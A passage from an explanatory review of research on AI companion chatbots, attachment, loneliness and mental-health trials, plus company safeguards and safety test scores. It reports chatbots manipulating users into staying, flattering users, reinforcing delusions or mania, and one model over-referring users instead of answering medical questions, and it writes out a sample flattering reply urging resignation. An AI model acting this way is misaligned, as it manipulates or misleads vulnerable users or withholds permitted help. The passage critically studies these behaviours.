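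Changes over longer periods are harder to study experimentally. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes an analysis of public Reddit posts by nearly 2,000 users of the companion app Replika. Users found support in the app, but their posts also showed more signs of distress. Talayeh Aledavood of Aalto University thinks unfailing support makes human relationships seem more demanding by comparison, so people gradually stop reaching out. People may also take up Replika when their lives are getting worse, in which case the distress in their posts would have grown without it.

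### Grief when a chatbot changes

Someone who relies on a chatbot also relies on the company that runs it. In February 2023, Replika's owner abruptly removed erotic role-play from the app after an Italian regulator raised concerns about minors. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model with GPT-5, which many users found colder.

*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study of both updates by Julian De Freitas, who also led the study of farewells, and his colleagues. They examined 54,861 Reddit posts, comparing the 30 days before each update with the 30 days after. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT forum. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". About 20% of Replika posts and 15% of ChatGPT posts that expressed this kind of loss also mentioned mental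 health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

These figures describe posts, so we can't conclude that a quarter of Replika's users became unhappy. People who are upset about an update have a reason to write about it, while contented users may not post. Some complaints were presumably also about losing a useful or paid-for feature, though the researchers did find a rise in sadness and anger about loss specifically.

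In a study of the #Keep4o campaign, in which users demanded GPT-4o's return, posts with stronger complaints about having no choice were more likely to contain demands for rights and fair treatment, The Decoder reports. But they were no more likely to contain expressions of grief or attachment, which appeared in 13% to 17% of posts regardless of how strong the complaint was. The sample was small, but the result suggests that letting users keep the old model would address the complaint about choice, and that the grief has a different source.

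Some users would not accept any other product as a substitute for GPT-4o. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote about a companion. Fortune (2026) reported that others were trying to recreate the model on their own computers by using the original to train a copy.

Grief shows that a bond mattered to someone, not that it was bad for them. People also grieve when a dog dies or a favourite café closes. But a company can change an AI companion overnight for millions of people, for reasons unrelated to its users. De Freitas says that attachment to an AI "is not problematic per se" and can give people security and support. He is concerned about how vulnerable it makes them to a company's decisions.

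### The dispute over attachment and addiction

Researchers disagree about what to call these bonds. In psychology, attachment means more than fondness. John Bowlby developed attachment theory to explain children's ties to their parents. In his theory, a child stays close to an attachment figure, turns to them when frightened, protests when separated from them, and uses them as a secure base, a source of confidence for exploring the world.

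In an article summarised by Harvard Business School's AI Institute, De Freitas argues that attachment theory is the right framework for AI companions because they engage the systems that govern how people give and receive care. *Human-AI attachment* (2026) adapts the concept of attachment to mean an emotional bond that the AI does not reciprocate.

A more sceptical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots, as Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots*. It concluded that people do form meaningful connections with these systems, but the studies did not show that the connections amount to true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. The review instead describes a wide spectrum of involvement.

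The experiments give the sceptics some support. The diary study shows people turning to chatbots when distressed, and the Reddit posts show them protesting at separation. But none of this research tested whether people use a chatbot as a secure base. Researchers could test this by checking whether regular users become more willing to have a difficult conversation with a friend or apply for a job. If they withdraw instead, the chatbot is comforting them without giving them the confidence to do such things.

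The evidence for addiction is weaker. The closest recognised diagnosis is gaming disorder, for which the World Health Organization requires that people lose control over their gaming, put it ahead of other activities and continue despite harm. The pattern must seriously impair their lives and normally last at least twelve months. Separation distress on a Friday afternoon falls far short of these criteria, and a four-week trial with sessions of five to ten minutes can't show that any of them are met.

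Kirk and colleagues also point out that a larger dose of a drug usually makes dependence worse, while their most relationship-seeking model produced less attachment than the moderate one. This argument is less persuasive than it sounds, because λ measures how friendly the chatbot is, not how much people use it. Most people may dislike a chatbot that is too friendly, but that doesn't show what happens when someone heavily uses one they like.

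They think displacement describes most users better, meaning that chatting takes time from sleep, exercise or friends without doing direct harm. The distinction affects what would help. Someone who has lost control of their use may need treatment, and a reminder to take a break will probably achieve little. If someone chats every night because nobody else is awake, limiting the app would remove a comfort without easing the loneliness, whereas a regular evening with other people might make the chats unnecessary.

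## Whether the benefits last

Making a chatbot friendlier, as Kirk and colleagues did, or giving it a more expressive voice, as Fang and colleagues did, brought no clear gain in wellbeing after four weeks. But both trials used general-purpose models. Other researchers have tested chatbots built or instructed to treat depression, prevent distress or ease loneliness. Whether these seem to work depends partly on the comparison:

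apparent benefit = average improvement with the chatbot − average improvement in the comparison group

Suppose depression scores fall by 6 points during a month with a chatbot, but also fall by 2 points among people on a waiting list, 3 among people who keep a journal and 5 among people who talk to a friend every day. The chatbot's apparent benefit is then 4 points compared with waiting, 3 compared with keeping a journal and 1 compared with talking to a friend. The first comparison is relevant to someone who would otherwise get no help, and the last to someone who could call a friend instead.

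### Compared with a waiting list

The best-known trial tested Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College trained on therapy dialogues selected by experts. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) recruited 210 US adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. They had symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder, and many were in more than one group. The researchers randomly assigned 106 people to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users to chat every day for four weeks, and they could use it without prompts for another four.

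The average user sent 260 messages, according to the National Elf Service's review of the trial, *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. The table shows how far depression scores fell on the nine-item Patient Health Questionnaire, which runs from 0 to 27.

| Average fall since the start | Therabot | Waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 4 weeks | 6.13 | 2.63 | 3.50 |
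| After 8 weeks | 7.93 | 4.22 | 3.71 |

The waiting-list group also improved over the eight weeks, by more than half as much as the Therabot group. People often join a trial when they feel especially bad, and many then recover somewhat with or without treatment. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports a 51% average reduction in depression symptoms, but that figure describes the Therabot group alone. The group's average score fell by 7.93 points, which implies a starting score of about 15.5. If the waiting-list group started at the same level, its symptoms fell by about 27%, and Therabot accounts for the remaining reduction of roughly 24 percentage points.

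That is still a substantial benefit. Anxiety and weight concerns also improved more with Therabot, by 0.79 and 0.63 standard deviations after eight weeks. The advantage in depression did not shrink after the prompts stopped. But users still had the app, so the trial doesn't show what happens when people lose access to it.

A waiting list is an easy comparison to beat, however. People on it know they are missing out, and some may put off looking for other help because they expect to get the chatbot later. The trial also can't show whether Therabot's exercises, its sympathetic replies, the daily prompts or the attention of a research team made the difference. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care*, a review that calls the trial a landmark, recommends larger trials with active comparisons, in which the other group also receives some kind of support.

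Nicholas Jacobson, the trial's senior author, told Dartmouth that the results were comparable to those of outpatient therapy. But no group in the trial saw a therapist, so his comparison is between different patients in different studies. Users rated their "therapeutic alliance" with Therabot (trust and collaboration) about as highly as patients usually rate theirs with a human therapist.

Staff also read Therabot's replies after it had sent them and contacted users when something was wrong. According to National Elf Service, staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. Users sent about 27,600 messages, so there was roughly one intervention per thousand. That rate is low, but a single bad reply to a suicidal user could be disastrous, and the trial provides little evidence of how users would have fared without the staff. Michael Heinz, the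 trial's first author, says that no generative AI is ready to work fully autonomously in mental health.

Flourish, the app that used no emotional pressure in De Freitas's study of farewells, is meant for people who are not ill. Its chatbot, Sunnie, asks about the user's mood, talks for a few minutes and suggests an activity, such as a breathing exercise or complimenting someone. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 undergraduates at three US institutions to the app or a waiting list for six weeks.

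By the end, app users reported somewhat more positive mood than the control group (d = 0.33). Loneliness fell in both groups, but slightly faster among app users. App users' resilience and sense of belonging also rose a little. Their mindfulness and "flourishing", a broad measure that includes meaning and relationships, held steady while the control group's declined.

The improvement in mood came from increased calm among app users. "Vigour", a pleasant mood with high arousal, did not change significantly, and the app had no significant effect on negative mood, depression, anxiety or stress. Cachia and colleagues point out that these students were mostly healthy to begin with and used the app for only about 5 to 20 minutes a week.

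The positive results are fragile. Six of the eight main measures of wellbeing improved significantly relative to the control group, with p-values between 0.02 and 0.047. None of the six would remain significant under a strict correction for testing eight outcomes, which requires a p-value of about 0.006 (0.05 divided by 8). All six effects were favourable, which is somewhat reassuring, but the measures overlap, so the results are not six independent confirmations.

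It is also unclear how much the students used Flourish. The paper gives an average of 3.49 days per week, but its counts for the three two-week periods add up to 15.9 days, or about 2.6 per week. Both figures come from the students' own reports. Only 43% met the researchers' request to use the app on at least two days a week throughout.

Two of the paper's six authors work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board. Another author, De Freitas, advises the company and holds shares in it. This conflict of interest bears on his comparison of Flourish with rival apps. The other authors, who led recruitment and data collection, had no such ties. The team registered its hypotheses in advance and published its data, so outsiders can check the analysis.

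### Compared with another chatbot

In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues tested whether ChatMind, an app that uses solution-focused therapy, works better than a chatbot people already have on their phones. ChatMind asks users what the problem is and what they hope for, then helps them find a small step towards what they hope for.

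The researchers randomly assigned English-speaking adults to nine sessions with ChatMind over three weeks, nine conversations with ChatGPT, or no treatment. They told the ChatGPT group to talk about whatever was bothering them, as if to a therapy chatbot. The analysis included 147 people, none of whom were in psychiatric treatment when they joined.

Depression scores fell by 2.67 points more with ChatMind than with no treatment (d = 0.47), and by 2.47 points more with ChatGPT (d = 0.44). Both differences were statistically significant. The two chatbots differed by only 0.19 points, which was far from significant. A trial that compared ChatMind only with no treatment would have made the therapy app look successful without showing that ChatGPT users improved about as much.

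The trial doesn't establish that the two chatbots are equally good, because with 44 people assigned to ChatMind and 60 to ChatGPT, it was too small to detect anything but a large difference. The confidence interval for the difference between them runs from 2.59 points in ChatMind's favour to 2.20 in ChatGPT's, and either extreme is nearly as large as the benefit over no treatment.

The benefit over no treatment is uncertain too. Neither chatbot significantly improved anxiety, wellbeing or scores on another depression scale, which includes how much depression interferes with daily life. The falls of about 2.5 points were also below the paper's threshold of 3.3 points for a clinically important change. Only 60% to 65% of each group completed the final survey. In the ChatMind group, 39% completed all their sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group. ChatMind's rate may be lower partly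 because people needed a promotional code to open it.

Kuta had worked for the company that owns ChatMind and helped develop the app, but researchers outside the company analysed the data. The team recruited some participants through a wellbeing app that the company also owns. However, ChatMind tied with ChatGPT, which is unlikely to be the result the company wanted.

Woebot, an older chatbot that followed scripts instead of generating its replies, taught students techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, such as questioning their gloomy thoughts. The review *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* describes a two-week trial in which Woebot's users became less depressed than students who received only information (d of about 0.44). As with ChatMind and ChatGPT, anxiety did not differ significantly between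 the groups.

Woebot's advantage over information was about as large as ChatGPT's advantage over no treatment, and information is probably harder to outperform. We can't rank the chatbots from these results, because the trials had different participants and lengths. But the results suggest that a chatbot can help with depression without improvising sympathetic replies, and that some of Therabot's benefit may come from established exercises. None of these trials compared warm and neutral versions of the same treatment, so we can't tell how much emotionally rich text contributes.

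### Compared with another person

Loneliness is harder for a chatbot to relieve than low mood, because a lonely person lacks other people. In a trial published in 2026, Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia and the University of Pennsylvania compared texting a chatbot with texting a human stranger. They randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks: texting another new student, texting a chatbot called Sam, or writing one sentence in a journal (UBC Psychology, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*).

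The researchers designed Sam, a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o mini, to be the ideal supportive friend. They instructed it to listen actively, show empathy and help the student through the first months of university. Students sent about as many messages to Sam as others sent to their human partners. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted another student, but by about 2% both among those who texted Sam and among those who kept a journal, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Texting Sam therefore reduced loneliness no more than journaling, which took perhaps a minute a day.

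Negative mood was lower after a chat with Sam than after journaling. This fits the gains in happiness that Heffner and colleagues found after a single conversation. But two weeks of chats did not reduce loneliness, and positive mood improved only among students with a human partner, according to Metko's summary in the newsletter BrainPost.

Sam's messages also contained more empathy than the human partners' messages. If feeling less lonely depended mainly on receiving kind words, Sam should have reduced loneliness more than the human partners did. Li suggests that people also need to give support, so that they feel they matter to someone. The chat logs fit this idea, since students expressed much more empathy towards other students than towards Sam.

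There are simpler explanations, though. A fellow student can suggest lunch or pass on an invitation to a party. Petrova (2026) reports in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that a third of the students with human partners exchanged contact details at the end. The pairs had also met briefly in person before texting. To isolate the effect of giving support, researchers could pair students with someone in another country whom they will never meet. They could also have the chatbot ask for support, but Hiniker and colleagues list asking to be cared for among the ways companion apps exploit their users.

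The trial does not show that chatbots make people lonelier. Its participants were also students who were not very lonely at the start and had hundreds of potential friends nearby. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author, thinks AI companions could be more valuable to isolated people, such as some elderly adults. For a widower who can't easily leave the house, the realistic alternative to a chatbot may be an evening alone. Another option is a volunteer who texts him every day, which the trial suggests would be worth testing.

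A chatbot may have more lasting value when it helps people deal with each other. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes another experiment by Dunn and colleagues, in which people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, and the other half used an AI for something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to go through with the conversation. Dunn thinks the AI mainly helped them work out how to begin. A secure base should have this kind of effect, but a chatbot can help someone rehearse without any emotional bond.

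### A year of chatbot use and loneliness

Two weeks may be too short for harm to appear, especially if chatbots increase loneliness by gradually displacing friends. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed 2,149 adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia for twelve months, surveying them up to four times, four months apart. In each survey, 26% to 30% said they had used chatbots socially, for example for companionship or advice on life decisions (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*).

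Greater emotional isolation predicted more social use of chatbots four months later, and more use predicted greater isolation four months after that. Leaving out refinements, studies of this kind estimate an equation such as:

isolation in May = a + b × isolation in January + c × chatbot use in January

A positive c means that among people who were equally isolated in January, those who used chatbots more tended to be more isolated by May. Researchers can swap the two variables to test whether isolation in January predicts chatbot use in May.

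This is better evidence than a single survey, because loneliness in May can't have caused chatbot use in January. But something else may have caused both. Suppose a woman learns in January that her best friend will emigrate in March. She starts confiding in ChatGPT that week, and by May she is lonelier than before. Her case would count as chatbot use predicting loneliness, although the chats may have helped her cope.

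Folk and Dunn tried to allow for such changes by asking about major events, including moving house and break-ups. Such a list would include the woman's own move but probably not her friend's.

The result also depends on the measure of loneliness. The study measured emotional isolation with a single question about how isolated people had felt. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Dunn attributes this to the broader measure capturing a more stable part of how people see themselves, which a few months of chatting would hardly change. The isolation result may also be partly due to chance, because the analyses were exploratory. Another limitation is that only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys.

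Folk told 404 Media that the effects in both directions were small and about equal. He advised against calling them a "spiral", since other changes in people's lives could explain them. Zhao and colleagues' trial of going without AI is more convincing evidence that AI use can increase loneliness, though its results may not apply to people who use AI for comfort.

Petrova (2026), in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, reports on an experiment in which 167 students read about talking to a chatbot instead of using one. The chatbot was either empathetic and used emoticons, or gave standard, robotic replies. Students who imagined the empathetic chatbot gave answers indicating better psychological wellbeing but worse social wellbeing (relationships with other people). In a second experiment with 350 students, the effect was stronger when they imagined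 the chatbot sitting beside them in augmented reality.

The word "damaging" in the headline goes well beyond this evidence, because the students only read a scenario, which couldn't show whether their friendships would deteriorate. They were in effect predicting how such a chatbot would affect them, and they may have drawn on the common belief that AI friends are pleasant but isolating. People often get such predictions wrong. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, strangers were less judgemental than people had expected. Even Li, who studies loneliness, had thought that Sam might help students as much as a human partner would.

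The table compares the six studies. None of the four trials with real chatbots measured people's wellbeing weeks after they had stopped using one.

| Study | Duration | Comparison | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | 8 weeks | Waiting list | Depression, anxiety, weight concerns | All improved more with Therabot |
| Flourish | 6 weeks | Waiting list | Positive mood, loneliness, depression, anxiety | Small gains in mood and loneliness, no clear effect on depression or anxiety |
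| ChatMind | 3 weeks | No treatment, ChatGPT | Depression, anxiety | Better than no treatment on one of two depression scales, no clear difference from ChatGPT, no clear effect on anxiety |
| Sam | 2 weeks | Journaling, another student | Loneliness | No better than journaling; only texting a student reduced it |
| Four-country survey | 12 months | None assigned | Emotional isolation | Chatbot use and isolation each predicted a later rise in the other |
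| Imagined chatbot | One session | A less empathetic imagined chatbot | Self-rated wellbeing | Better psychological wellbeing, worse social wellbeing |

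## Safeguards for chatbots meant to support wellbeing

Developers can try to keep the comfort that emotionally rich text gives while reducing flattery and overreliance. They can change what they reward in training, what the chatbot writes in each reply, how a session runs, or how the chatbot connects users with other people. Companies already use versions of all these safeguards, but researchers have tested few of them on people.

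### Training for later effects

Preference training relies on quick ratings, and after the GPT-4o update OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A simple way to do so is to add a later rating to the immediate one:

score = rating now + w × rating later

Suppose a chatbot's replies are scored by the user's immediate rating plus w times his rating, a month later, of how much good such replies did him. A lonely man gives "I'm always here for you" a 4 when he reads it and a 1 a month later, for a total of 4 + w. He gives a reply that encourages him to ring his brother a 3 both times, for a total of 3 + 3w. The second reply scores higher if w is above 0.5. Ordinary preference training leaves out the later rating, which sets w to zero, so it favors the first reply.

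The later rating is hard to collect and to link to any one reply. Most people who answer still use the app, so the score mostly misses those who left because it made them lonelier. A company could track loneliness directly, but it would then be collecting health data to tune a product.

Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues argue in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* that as chatbots become more personal, people form lasting relationships with them, and these relationships can change what people want. The man may give the first reply a high rating even after a month because talking to the chatbot has led him to prefer its company.

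Developers can also make a model less relationship-seeking. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, this safeguard reduced attachment but slightly lowered mood, and it had no proven benefit to wellbeing.

OpenAI limits relationship-like behavior most strictly for teenagers. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI trains the model not to take part in romantic role-play with under-18s or present itself as a substitute for their relationships. For users of any age, the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships. The teenage version of ChatGPT also must not suggest that it has personal feelings for the user, the technology columnist Elgan (2026) reports in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*. He argues that OpenAI could protect adults in the same way but chooses not to.

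### Three replies to a man who wants to quit his job

Suppose a man writes to a chatbot, thrilled that he has finished an app that reminds people to water their plants. Nobody else has used it yet, but he plans to resign from his job tomorrow to work on it full time.

A flattering reply might be: "This is incredible! You've spotted something everyone else missed, and your passion will carry you. Hand in that notice!"

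A cold reply might be: "You have no users and no revenue. Most new apps earn little. Resigning is not advisable."

A well-calibrated reply might be: "You sound thrilled, and finishing an app in your evenings takes persistence. I can't tell yet whether people will pay for it. Most new apps earn very little, so I'd roughly guess you have a one in ten chance of being able to live off it within two years. Before you resign, could you ask twenty strangers to use it for a month and then pay for it? You'd still have your salary while you find out."

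The flattering and calibrated replies both respond to his excitement, but the flattering one also treats it as evidence that the app will succeed. The calibrated reply praises something he has done. The cold reply ignores how he feels. This doesn't make its facts less true, but it may lead him to use a more agreeable chatbot.

The replies also differ in what they imply about his chances. The flattering one suggests success is nearly certain. The cold one points him in the right direction but doesn't include how bad the odds are. The calibrated one gives a number, labelled as a guess, and explains its basis. An adviser is well calibrated if about one in ten of the plans it rates at 10% succeed. Starting from the usual success rate for apps is sensible, because Cho and Koshiyama found that the inconsistency in models' estimates disappeared when the question stated the actual rate.

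Finally, in the flattering reply the chatbot urges him to take a step that is hard to reverse, and in the cold reply it only tells him not to. In the calibrated reply, it proposes a test that could prove him wrong. In Batista and Griffiths' number experiment, whether the examples could disprove a guess mattered more than praise.

Some invented figures show what that test is worth. Suppose success would bring him 150,000, failure after resigning would cost him 30,000 in lost pay, and his chance is 10%. If he resigns tomorrow, his expected result is:

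0.10 × 150,000 − 0.90 × 30,000 = −12,000

Now suppose that a good app passes the month's trial 80% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time. The chance that his app is good and passes is 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08. The chance that it is bad and passes anyway is 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18. If he resigns only after a pass, the expected result is:

0.08 × 150,000 − 0.18 × 30,000 = 6,600

A pass would raise his chance of success to 0.08/0.26, or about 31%. The trial makes a losing bet favourable, and he doesn't have to give up the app.

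Shi, Mehreen and colleagues tested how this mix of warmth about feelings and directness about facts affects a model's accuracy, but not how it affects people's decisions.

The calibrated reply can still go wrong. "One in ten" sounds more exact than it is, and it could discourage the rare person whose app is exceptional. The man may also take the kind first sentence as approval and skim the rest, since people in Cheng and colleagues' research often took neutral replies as agreement. If he mentions that he hasn't slept for three nights, the chatbot should ask about his sleep before it discusses the app, because his excitement may be a symptom of mania.

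### Break reminders and clean goodbyes

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) lists break reminders during long sessions among the company's safeguards. A reminder interrupts a habit and gives the user a moment to decide whether to continue. The announcement contains no figures on how many people take a break after a reminder or whether they feel better for it.

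Reminders triggered by long sessions leave much of the problem unaddressed. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, separation distress rose with only five to ten minutes of conversation a day. A widower who chats for twenty minutes every night would never see a reminder set for three hours. He would see one triggered by consecutive days of use, but so would people for whom the chat is a harmless routine, and they might find it annoying.

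A break reminder can also appear at a bad moment. Someone halfway through describing an assault may take "Time for a break?" as a sign that even the chatbot wants them to stop. People who see the message too often will learn to dismiss it without reading it.

There is better evidence for replying to a goodbye without pressing the user to stay. De Freitas and colleagues' farewell experiment in effect tested this safeguard, and people left sooner after the neutral reply than after any of the manipulative ones. The reply can still be warm, as in "Good night, I hope the interview goes well." But if a user's goodbye suggests suicide, the chatbot should keep the conversation open long enough to ask whether they are safe and direct them to help.

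### Pointing users towards other people

OpenAI trains ChatGPT to encourage real-world connection when users seem too attached. In its published example, a user prefers talking to AIs over people, and the model answers, "I'm here to add to the good things people give you, not replace them".

The rest of that reply is less convincing. The line "I can be here anytime you want to think out loud" resembles the reminders of availability that Volpato and colleagues found in the transcripts of frequent users. The reply ends with a question about why talking to the chatbot feels easier than talking to people. This could help the user understand what they are avoiding, but it also keeps the conversation going.

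In the university trial, only texting another student reduced loneliness, which is a good reason for chatbots to point users towards other people. But the researchers arranged those partners, whereas a chatbot can only suggest that someone find one. OpenAI reports how often its models' replies follow its rules, but does not report how often users then call a friend.

The closest test is Dunn and colleagues' experiment, in which people who had used an AI to prepare for a difficult conversation were more likely to have it. This suggests that a chatbot should help the man write the first sentence of a message to his brother rather than tell him that he deserves connection. For someone who has no brother or friend to write to, the general advice may only be a reminder that they have no one. A chatbot could ask who is in the user's life before it recommends contacting anyone.

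### Crisis referral

Referral is the most widely accepted safeguard when a user may be suicidal. ChatGPT gives crisis helpline details, and OpenAI moves some sensitive conversations to models it considers safer.

*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an option that OpenAI added for adults in May 2026. A user can name one trusted person, such as a friend or relative, and OpenAI may notify that person if automated systems and trained reviewers detect a serious risk of self-harm. The feature extends an alert that parents of teenagers with linked accounts could already receive.

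Alerts to parents can fail. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, reports on more than 4,000 prompts that testers entered before and after the launch of the teenage version. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, but no alerts arrived. The institute rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for under-18s, although ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play as promised. Parents who rely on an alert that fails may be worse off than those who never expected one and ask more questions.

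Specialised apps have also failed tests of how they respond to a crisis. In one, none of 29 mental health chatbots fully met the standard, according to *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (Moen, 2026), which collects published tests. Moen writes for the maker of a rival wellbeing app, so the selection of tests may not be impartial.

Referring too many people also does harm. In tests by Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, one small model sometimes referred users elsewhere instead of answering a medical question. Users who fear that a chatbot will alert someone may also stop mentioning suicidal thoughts. The trusted-contact feature carries less of this risk than a compulsory alert would, because adults choose whether to name a contact and whom to name.

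### How many ChatGPT users seem too attached

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week and 0.03% of messages show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The company looks for signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. It separately estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, a group that only partly overlaps with the first.

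In September 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reported that more than a billion people used ChatGPT each week. If the share was still 0.15%, that would be about 1.5 million people.

The true number could be quite different, because when a condition is rare, false alarms can make up a large share of the people a detector flags. Suppose that 1,000 of a million users are too attached. A detector finds 800 of them and wrongly flags only 0.07% of the other 999,000, which is about 700 people. It flags 1,500 people in total, or 0.15%, although the true rate is 0.10%, and nearly half of those flagged are false alarms. OpenAI warns of this difficulty and says its estimates may change materially. The detector also relies only on what people write, so it might miss a woman who cancels evenings with friends to talk to ChatGPT about films but never mentions cancelling them.

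### The rise from 50% to 97%

The same announcement reported that an update on 3 October had made ChatGPT's default model much better at handling emotional reliance. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, an automated grader judged 97.6% of the new model's replies compliant with OpenAI's rules, compared with 50.7% for the August version. These scores come from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which reports the company's tests of the model.

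By that measure, bad replies fell by 95%, from 49.3% to 2.4%. OpenAI's other measurements show smaller improvements. It estimated that bad replies in such conversations fell by about 80% in real use. Clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from the older GPT-4o.

The figures could all be correct, because they come from comparisons with two different models, GPT-4o and August's GPT-5. But the test exaggerates how bad the August model was in everyday use. OpenAI built it around cases in which its existing models were not giving ideal replies, so the 50% does not mean that half of all users with signs of attachment were getting bad replies.

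The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of replies about mental health, reliance and suicide. Two people who each approved half the replies at random would agree 50% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for such luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If chance agreement is 50%, the clinicians' kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement. If experts disagree this often, a score of 97% can only mean that the replies follow OpenAI's own rules, not that 97% of them would satisfy any given psychologist.

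### Scores in 2026

The gain has mostly lasted. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reported that both models did slightly worse on tests of reliance. In live use, the Instant model also seemed slightly worse, though the evidence was weak, while the Thinking model was clearly better than its predecessor. Test results can differ from live measurements because the tests use very long conversations that already contain bad replies from earlier models.

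The company then moved to a harder test, in which a model talks to a simulated user who tries to draw out bad behaviour, and the company grades every reply. The original test graded one reply at the end of a fixed conversation. The table shows compliance on emotional reliance from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6* (August 2026), alongside results from the original test.

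| System card | Test | Model | Compliant replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Fixed conversations | GPT-5 Instant, August version | 50.7% |
| October 2025 | Fixed conversations | GPT-5 Instant, October version | 97.6% |
| May 2026 | Simulated users | GPT-5.1 Instant | 97.6% |
| May 2026 | Simulated users | GPT-5.2 Instant | 99.2% |
| May 2026 | Simulated users | GPT-5.3 Instant | 99.5% |
| May 2026 | Simulated users | GPT-5.5 Instant | 96.3% |
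| August 2026 | Simulated users | GPT-5.3 Instant | 98.7% |
| August 2026 | Simulated users | GPT-5.5 Instant, June version | 98.9% |
| August 2026 | Simulated users | GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.1% |

GPT-5.3 Instant scored 99.5% in May and 98.7% in August, which shows why OpenAI warns against comparing scores from different system cards. In the August card, GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower than the model it replaced. OpenAI calls the two models' reliance scores comparable and found no increase in undesirable replies in live tests, but it reported a statistically significant drop in the self-harm score, from 96.7% to 90.1%.

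A few percentage points can matter in a long conversation. If 3.9% of replies break the rules and each reply is independent of the others, the chance of at least one bad reply in twenty is:

1 − 0.961^20 = 0.55

For the June model, with 1.1% bad replies, it is 0.20. In reality, bad replies probably cluster in the same conversations, which would lower both figures. The simulated users also provoke the model much more than most real users would. Even so, a score of 96% per reply does not mean that 96% of conversations go well.

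Models score lower on OpenAI's stricter test for under-18s. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.1% on reliance in August, compared with 93.7% for the June model, but the difference was not statistically significant. The September card for GPT-6 Astra reports an improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. A month later, testing by the Youth AI Safety Institute found that some protections had become worse with the teenage version, so better scores on a company's test do not guarantee a safer product.

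### Anthropic, Google and outside testers

Under the rules Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, which it calls a constitution, Claude may give emotional support but should show that it cares about the person having other sources of support. It should also avoid encouraging reliance that the person would not endorse on reflection. This standard is close to the test of later endorsement for manipulation and has the same weakness, because the chatbot may have shaped the person's judgement.

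Google's Frontier Safety Framework, which addresses severe risks from its most capable models, has included harmful manipulation since September 2025. This category covers models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale in high-stakes situations. A chatbot that led one user to become a little too attached to it would fall far below that threshold.

The companies' safety measurements are hard to compare because each company designs its own tests. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of difficult extended conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 56% for Opus 4.1. OpenAI reported a score of 91% on self-harm in October 2025, but it used different conversations and different rules for judging them, so the higher score doesn't show that ChatGPT was safer.

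Transluce, a research organisation, published a common test for AI models in August 2026. The test simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users and 77 versions of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers. The users had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Automated judges scored 14 behaviours that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

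GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the simulated conversations, compared with about 2% to 36% for the newest models. All three companies reduced the problem, but large differences between models remain. The newer models almost never endorsed suicide, and they connected users with human support more often.

The failures that remained often began with a practical request. Some models still helped with creative writing when details suggested it was about the user's own suicide. Apart from banners with crisis resources, the consumer apps were not generally safer than the versions developers use to build their own products. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about real conversations, which made the simulated users more realistic. Because the users were simulated, no real person was in danger, but the test also can't show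 how anyone would have reacted.

### What benchmarks of emotional behaviour score

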